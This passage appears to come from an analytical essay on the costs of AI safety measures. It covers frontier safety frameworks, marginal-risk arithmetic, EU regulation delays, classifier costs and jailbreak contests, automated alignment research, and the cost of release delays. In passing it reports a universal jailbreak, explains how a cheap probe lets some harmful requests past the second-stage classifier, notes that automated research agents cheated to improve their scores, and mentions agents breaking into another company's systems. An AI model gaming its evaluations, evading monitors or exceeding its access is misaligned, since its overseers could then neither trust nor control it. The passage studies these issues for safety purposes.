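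Anthropic nevertheless announced on November 30 that it would delay its next training run. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October version of the share filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay counts against the strongest version of that reading. But it doesn't restore the old promise, because the delay is voluntary and the company can end it.

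### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's frontier safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. In the version of April 2025, OpenAI classifies capabilities that could lead to severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" capability makes existing routes to such harm easier, and a "Critical" one opens new routes. If another developer releases a system with either level of capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet further conditions:

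- OpenAI judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

As written, these conditions are stricter than Anthropic's. If Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve the report. Anthropic's rules govern who decides and what they disclose, but don't limit how much risk the decision may add. The approval requirement is also a weaker check than it appears because, as Mowshowitz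 points out, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents it from becoming the least careful developer, but doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's filter against biological weapons blocks 99% of dangerous requests. A rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 80%, and OpenAI lowers its own to 85%. If a third company then releases a model that blocks 30%, OpenAI could go down to 35% and still be more careful than that company. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

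Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new rules may change what the April 2025 version says about competitors.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of its recommended safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework recommends these safeguards for the whole industry, and says they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It doesn't specify how many others would have to adopt them, or what Google DeepMind would still do if they refused.

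Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, includes a comparison with rivals in its definition of danger. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the risk couldn't be reduced sufficiently. A model doesn't meet the first condition if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Meta therefore needs no special permission to relax a safeguard when rivals release dangerous models, because each release can make Meta's next model count as less dangerous.

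### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic defends the change by distinguishing between the risk its own models pose and the overall risk to the world. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models and would lose its influence on policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

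This argument depends on Anthropic's influence over other developers. If it had none, its pause would only remove one source of danger. Amodei believes the influence is large. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that after a few such messages those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. Amodei is an interested party describing his own strategy. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

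The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence of influence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's first policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then turned the idea into law. However, Anthropic had this influence while it was promising to stop if necessary. This history shows that a cautious developer near the frontier can affect its rivals, but not that it must give up its caution to stay there.

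Critics reply that a promise to pause is easy to keep while safeguards match capabilities, and is only useful if it holds when pausing would mean falling behind rivals. Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's reasoning and finds it worrying that the strongest promise in the industry disappeared without anyone acting in bad faith. The same post notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but doesn't claim that one caused the other.

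Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. In a second post, he describes the new policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He also points out that if Anthropic's list for the industry is what safety requires, a company that does less is, by Anthropic's own account, not doing enough. Holden Karnofsky, who argued within Anthropic for the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals.

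Pressure from rivals can't explain all the changes Anthropic has made to its safety policy. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching that level, before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publishing those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

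In another case, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic says the shorter interval led to rushed tests, which may well be true. Developers revise voluntary rules when they prove inconvenient or badly designed, and outsiders find it hard to tell which. This makes it less likely that the old promise would have held under serious pressure, even without an explicit clause about competitors.

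The critics are therefore right that the new policy offers little assurance in a close race, but they probably overestimate what the old one offered. A conditional promise can be a real commitment if others can check the condition. For example, a rival could hold a company to the promise "We will wait if our rivals wait." Anthropic's promise to wait until it no longer believes it has a significant lead is much weaker, because only Anthropic knows what it believes.

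### The arithmetic of marginal risk

The marginal-risk argument sounds most persuasive when a rival is already very dangerous. Suppose that a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and a careful developer's has a 1% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%

Now the careful developer relaxes its controls to keep up, and its own risk rises to 3%. The total becomes

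1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85%

Relaxing the rules has added 2 percentage points to the developer's own risk of causing a catastrophe and 1.9 to the total risk. The rival's recklessness is little excuse, because the careful developer's accident makes no difference only when the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway, which is 5% of the time. In general, if the rival's risk is r, an increase of d in the developer's own risk raises the total by (1 − r) × d. The rival's risk would have to be 50% for the total to rise by only half of d.

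Adding more rivals doesn't change this much either. Ten independent rivals with a 5% risk each would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The careful developer's extra 2 percentage points of risk would still raise the total by 1.2 points.

The result could be different if the developer has the influence Anthropic describes, because a developer that keeps up may be able to make its rival safer. Under the formula, a developer that lets its own risk rise from 1% to 3% would need to reduce its rival's risk from 5% to about 3% to bring the total back to 5.95%. It has to cut its rival's risk by about one point for each point it adds to its own, and a developer that uses this argument should be able to explain how it would do that.

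The argument against pausing alone is easier to defend for a careful developer than for a careless one. If the developer with a 1% risk pauses, only the rival's risk remains. The pause makes the world less safe if the rival's risk then rises from 5% to more than 5.95%. That small rise could happen if the rival had been copying the careful developer's safety research. If the developer that pauses has a 3% risk, the rival's would have to rise above 7.85%. A developer that relaxes its controls to stay in the race therefore weakens its reason for staying.

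The rival might also become safer after a pause. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development. Anthropic assumes the opposite, and neither assumption has been tested on real frontier developers.

Relaxing a safety rule can also change how rivals behave. If Amodei is right that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, some may copy its exceptions too. If the rival's risk rose from 5% to 6% because the careful developer had lowered the industry's standards, the total risk would be 8.82%, instead of the 7.85% calculated by assuming the rival's behaviour stays the same.

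### When a rival already permits the misuse

Misuse is different because attackers can choose which model to use. In a hypothetical case, 100 people want help breaking into company networks. A rival has released a model that helps anyone who asks, and 80 of the 100 can run it. One in ten of those 80 succeeds with its help, so there are 8 successful attacks. A careful developer has an equally capable model with a filter that blocks such requests.

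If the developer removes the filter and only the same 80 attackers can use its model, 8 attacks still succeed. In that case the marginal-risk argument is correct, because the filter was annoying legitimate users without protecting anyone. But if the developer's product is easier to use and also reaches the other 20 attackers, the number of successful attacks rises to 10. If its model is also better at the task and 15% of attackers succeed, the number rises to 15, almost twice as many as before.

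The argument for relaxing a rule also depends on the rival's model remaining available. A company that runs its model on its own computers can repair a weak filter next month, and attackers would then turn to any developer that had relaxed its own rules in the meantime. The argument is stronger when the rival's model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw the copies. Even then, the comparison is only with that particular model, so a developer can't use last year's open-weight model to justify removing the filter from a much stronger one.

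OpenAI's requirement that a change must not meaningfully add to overall risk fits this distinction well, if OpenAI applies it honestly. It would let OpenAI remove a filter that attackers can easily avoid by switching models, but would rarely allow changes that cause more accidents. Anthropic's policy fits the distinction less well. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do, although the marginal-risk argument is strongest for misuse. For models that could automate AI research, its commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. One of the main dangers of such models is that they act against their developers' intentions, which counts as an accident here, and an accident at a rival would not prevent one at Anthropic.

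### Shorter tests without a change of policy

Competition can also weaken a safety control even when the written rule stays the same. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its new models from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

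METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said that month that it had relatively little time. This supports the claim that tests had become shorter, but not that they had become worse. Automated testing can cover more questions in a day than a small team could ask in a month, but it can't easily replace a tester who notices something unexpected in the second month and investigates. The report didn't compare what the long and short tests found, and that comparison is needed to tell whether the shorter tests were worse.

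Outside evaluators have since gained better access in some respects. METR saw non-public data for its review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have not fully kept this promise because they want to protect their trade secrets. Even with better access, testers may still have too little time. Mills found doubts among employees of both companies, so some of the developers' own staff apparently did not consider the existing tests sufficient.

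### Governments that postpone their rules

Governments face a similar choice when they fear that strict rules will drive AI companies or investment to other countries. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. He replaced it with an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

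The European Union has postponed its AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The rules require companies to manage the risks of these systems, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most of these systems, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported that the package entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

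There was a good practical case for postponement. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise them. A company could have spent a lot of money on documentation and still not known whether it complied. Small companies would have suffered most, because they have fewer lawyers to interpret a vague duty. Under these conditions, a rule can add a lot of safety friction while doing little to improve safety. The Omnibus also tightened part of the Act by adding a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

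The competitive case was weaker. The Act applies to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American supplier of hiring software pays the cost of compliance there just as its European competitor does. European companies could still be at a disadvantage abroad if they design all their products to European standards, or at home if foreign suppliers offer them fewer tools. But the marginal-risk argument gives no support here, because an AI system that unfairly rejects a job applicant in Lyon harms her just as much if American employers are free to use the same system. For 16 more months, applicants like her will have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws and data protection law.

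In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can become more secure by giving up safety rules in order to lead in AI. He disputes three promises that its supporters make.

Supporters of deregulation promise a lasting technological lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead lasts only months, a country that deregulates gives up permanent protection for a temporary advantage. The figures are good evidence that a gap in test scores can close quickly, but they don't show that a short lead is worthless. In the race models, a small advantage can be decisive if the first to finish wins everything. Supporters would have to show that the real race works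 this way.

Relaxing safety rules is also meant to speed up innovation, but Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, while unclear liability discourages companies from acting. His example is environmental standards, which he says helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. A few successful companies can't show what regulation does on average, and his argument depends on the rules being well designed. It also gives some support to the EU's postponement, because duties without finished standards create the uncertainty he warns about. It would not support another postponement if the standards were ready by December 2027.

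The third promise is better national security. Abiri expects deregulation to weaken it by giving adversaries tools for information warfare in the near term, making biological weapons easier to obtain later, and eventually leading to the deployment of AI that nobody can control. His argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders, because a country that removes a safeguard against them exposes its own citizens as well as its rivals'. It has little to do with software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act addresses dangers much closer to the ones he describes through its separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm. The EU did not postpone those duties.

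## Making a safeguard cheaper to run

A developer can keep a safeguard that its rivals lack if it costs little enough. Leike thought an added cost of 10% might be prohibitive. One of Anthropic's safeguards originally added more than 20% to computing costs, but by the company's own figures it now adds about 1%. Anthropic has published costs and attack results for both versions, so we can check how much of the saving is real and whether the newer version still protects against attacks.

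### The first version

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but some users find ways around the training, which researchers call jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example conversations for each topic, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

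In a contest with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

The researchers then built a practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Its best-known figures have three different baselines:

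- Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the test used 10,000 automatically generated prompts.
- Computing costs rose by 23.7%, compared with running the same model without classifiers.
- Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

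These figures are for a version that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Anthropic also let the public attack the practical version for a week in February 2025. Participants who got past at least one of the test's eight questions spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight. Reducing refusals may therefore have removed some protection. However, participants got instant feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the test.

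### A cheap check on everything and a costly one on a few

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design that reuses activations, the large sets of numbers Claude produces while working out an answer. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The system averages this probability over neighbouring words so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it.

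The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already done most of what is needed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a probe could perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

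The probe scores every conversation. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, evaluates the request and the answer together. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer. Because the probe can't block anything by itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

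*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a test requiring little computation quickly ruled out most candidates.

The running cost of such a system is

cost = first stage + (share escalated × second stage)

Suppose the first stage adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model and escalates 2% of requests. The second stage would add 25% if it read every request. The total is 0.5% + (2% × 25%) = 1%. If the first stage escalated 20% of requests, the total would be 5.5%, so the design saves less where many harmless requests look suspicious.

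The formula also fits the reported savings. Cunningham and colleagues tried a small classifier as the first stage before they used a probe. It cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, that system costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% reduces this to about 0.055 units, which agrees with the eightfold saving they report.

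### Which figures are comparable?

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
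| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The probe system's widely quoted 40-fold saving is relative to the single classifier that reads requests and answers together, the most expensive design in the table. Relative to the older design, the saving is still about 29-fold.

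The fall from 23.7% to about 1% is less exact, because the 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4. A classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a model more expensive to run. Still, 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, which is roughly consistent with the 1% estimate.

The refusal figures are much less comparable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on a small sample with a filter for chemical weapons alone. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new system flagged in a month, on a different model. In the table's fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The older design already refused very little there because the researchers had set its threshold to block only 0.1%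 of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The evidence on protection is encouraging but limited. At the older design's rate, we would expect 3.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts. If breaches occur independently, we would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. So the cheap system is unlikely to be much weaker than the older one, but the test doesn't establish that it is stronger. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between tests. None of these counts can be compared with the 4.4% from the automated test in 2025.

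Paid attackers can also miss weaknesses. No participant in the contest to jailbreak the system with two successive classifiers found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the contest found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Harmful requests that the first stage misses

The second-stage classifier can't block a request that the probe doesn't flag. Suppose the probe flags 90% of harmful requests and the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests it reads. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe misses 100 and the classifier misses another 45, so 145 get through. If the classifier read every request, only 50 would get through. With the probe, even a perfect classifier would let through the 100 that the probe missed.

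The developer can reduce this loss by making the probe more sensitive. If the probe escalates 4% of all requests instead of 2%, the cost in the earlier example rises from 1% to 1.5%. If it then flags 98% of the harmful requests, 69 get through instead of 145. A developer that makes the probe less sensitive saves computing power and refuses fewer customers, but the lost protection may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

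This example assumes the classifier works equally well with or without the probe's score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two make different mistakes, so combining their scores catches more attacks than using either alone. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, a probe followed by a classifier did better than the same classifier run on everything, and used a hundredth of the computation. The researchers used the same recordings to choose how to weight the scores, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. A two-stage system can therefore be safer and cheaper to run, as long as the probe flags nearly all the harmful requests.

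### False refusals can rise while computing costs fall

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much stricter filters than earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" switched the user to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A day or so later, the question got a normal answer. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds that an immunologist triggered the filters with standard cancer terminology.

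Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would be affected. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% rate of false refusals, because a session can contain many requests, the filters cover more subjects, and being switched to a weaker model is milder than being refused. A few complaints also can't show how often harmless questions trigger the filters. But a filter can become cheap to run and still frustrate customers, as this episode shows. Anthropic had reason to block more, because Fable 5 has the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release. A developer can spend the savings from cheaper classifiers on wider filtering, but also on lower prices or faster development.

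Anthropic, which sells Claude, produced most of the figures for its classifiers. Outsiders, including the contest participants and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States, have attacked the system, but they can't check its computing costs or its refusal rate on real traffic without Anthropic's help. The company benefits if both look low. It did publish the prototype's 44% refusal rate and the successful public attack, which makes selective reporting somewhat less likely.

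### What safety training costs the model

Unlike classifiers, safety training changes the model itself and can worsen its reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that blunt refusal training lowered the accuracy of s1.1-32B by 31 points, but lowered that of DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, two models of about the same size, by about 15 points each. The same safety data can thus reduce one model's accuracy twice as much as another's.

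*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests why safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Safety examples usually come from people or another model, and their reasoning differs from what the model in training would write. Imitating them may disrupt the model's own reasoning. The paper proposes rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary safety training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one safety dataset and 21.2% on another, while maintaining safety. Reasoning also suffered more when the examples differed more from the model's own output, which supports the explanation. However, the gains are measured against a model that ordinary safety training had already damaged, so they don't show whether the safety tax disappeared.

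Sun and colleagues use another method to limit the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. They first teach the model to reason about safety, then train it on problems of moderate difficulty and reward answers that pass automatic checks. They report that reasoning stays intact, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

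The survey also reports that training on human feedback had made models worse at tasks outside mathematics and science, including translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. These losses matter commercially even if a model's mathematics scores stay the same, because many customers use it for everyday work with text. One of the best remedies was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model.

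### Making safety research cheaper

A developer also pays for the research that produces its safeguards, and AI may be able to do part of that research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. They later changed the title to the more cautious *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

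Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety tests, using

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 85%, for example, has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A method could still pass if it caused a drop too small to be statistically clear.

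The agents improved all ten behaviours, and their best methods also worked on a safety test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, while one researcher's full eight hours would cost $1,200.

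This comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The $4 covers only their use of Claude, not the chips for training or the people who built the tests. The agents could also learn from about 150 scored attempts, whereas the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the six human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

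The reported cost of an earlier experiment was more complete. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one. They spent 800 hours and about $18,000, or $22 an hour including model training. On a scale where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers, the agents reached 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.

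The August study had more success with a large model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of making a whole model safe, because the agent worked on only ten behaviours and used the same kind of automated audit to choose its method and to measure the result. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

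Automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating, and a more deceptive system might evade the monitor.

The study depends on good tests, so it doesn't show that agents can deal with dangers nobody has learned to measure. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues expect that safety could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, so safety research could fall behind even if it became much cheaper.

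## What a delay costs the developer that accepts it

A safeguard that is cheap to run may still delay a release. Anthropic estimates that its newest classifiers against weapons requests add about 1% to computing costs. But on November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" such models required (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

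Low running costs don't shorten the delay, because the work has to happen in sequence. The developer has to train the classifier, have testers attack it and then fix the weaknesses they find, and some of this can't start until the new model exists. Protection against theft has to be ready even earlier, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can keep them for good. Extra staff can speed up each step only to a limited extent.

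### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Amodei described several delays at once, and some news reports merged them.

| What Anthropic delayed | How long | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protect the weights from theft and improve alignment |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Prevent misuse |
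| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | Strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable successors | The first 14 days after training | Keep AI from speeding up its own development too much |

The six-week delay came before pretraining, the first stage of building a model, although Johnson's article presents it as a delay in releasing a finished one. No customer went without a product in December because of it. The cost to Anthropic will come later, when the model would otherwise have been on sale. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he also said that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

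The 14-day rule probably sets Anthropic back by much less than two weeks. It exempts safety research, and researchers can keep using the previous model for everything else, so the company loses only the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, Anthropic would lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace by waiting 14 days. It would lose 12 to 18 days under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants a law to impose on all frontier developers.

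In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and calculates that the rule would delay its arrival by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If each wait sets progress back by only 2.8 days, the total delay is only about 17 days. The rule does give staff two weeks to study a model before using it to help build another, which could be useful even if hardly any progress is lost.

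Even a light rule of this kind affects something Anthropic considers vital. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This may be why Amodei presents his voluntary measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, a framing noted in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

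### Six weeks as a share of a lead

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial in a race", and his own estimates of the gaps between developers support this. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

| Lead | Estimate | Six weeks as a share of it |
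| --- | --- | --- |
| One leading US developer over another | Rarely more than "a few months" (Amodei), taken here as three | Nearly half |
| US developers over Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months (Amodei) | 12% to 23% |
| Closed models over open-weight ones | About 4 months (Epoch AI) | About a third |

Amodei's figures are upper limits, so the true shares could be smaller. He also has an interest in making the sacrifice look big. Epoch AI has no such interest, but such comparisons depend on which models developers have released. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much stronger models in-house. If so, the real gap is wider than four months.

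A six-week delay in pretraining may reduce Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving their training methods in the meantime and use the improvements in the later run. The chips reserved for pretraining can serve customers or run experiments until then. But customers who move to a rival during the delay may stay there after it ends.

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled from what it was between March 2024 and October 2025, the same six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. According to Tech Trenches, METR made this estimate after working inside the company from August 12 to October 29, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which makes the equivalent delay 8 to 18 weeks.

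If rivals have sped up just as much, Anthropic still falls six weeks behind, but a customer who compares its products with a rival's will see twice the difference. Unless safety research has sped up too, Anthropic also gives up twice as much capability for six weeks of safety work that achieve only what they did a year ago.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. The estimate is still a better guide to how much progress a delay loses than the amount of code engineers ship. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods, but if a delay now lost eight times as much progress as before, METR should have found a much larger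 acceleration.

### What waiting costs in money

Anthropic had already told investors, in the risk factors of the prospectus it filed on October 26, that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect the weights against theft.

The prospectus also shows why an AI company can't easily rely on older products for revenue. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last reported quarter came from models less than six months old. A model released six weeks late has less time on sale before customers want something newer, unless the whole release schedule moves back too.

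We can roughly estimate how much revenue a delay would cost. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Suppose that new models caused all of this growth and that a six-week delay postponed all later growth by six weeks. Revenue would then be about 16% lower than without the delay, a loss of about $2.6 billion on quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because some customers would have signed up for the existing models anyway. But it leaves out customers permanently lost to rivals, and nobody knows how many there would be.

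Many costs continue during a delay. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is roughly $0.9 to $1.2 billion a week. A delay doesn't waste this money as long as the chips are used for other work, but Anthropic needs revenue to keep growing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned in its prospectus that its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

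Anthropic has enough money to wait through a delay. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. A start-up with a few months of cash could go bankrupt during a delay in which Anthropic would lose only part of its lead.

### Mythos, held back from February to June

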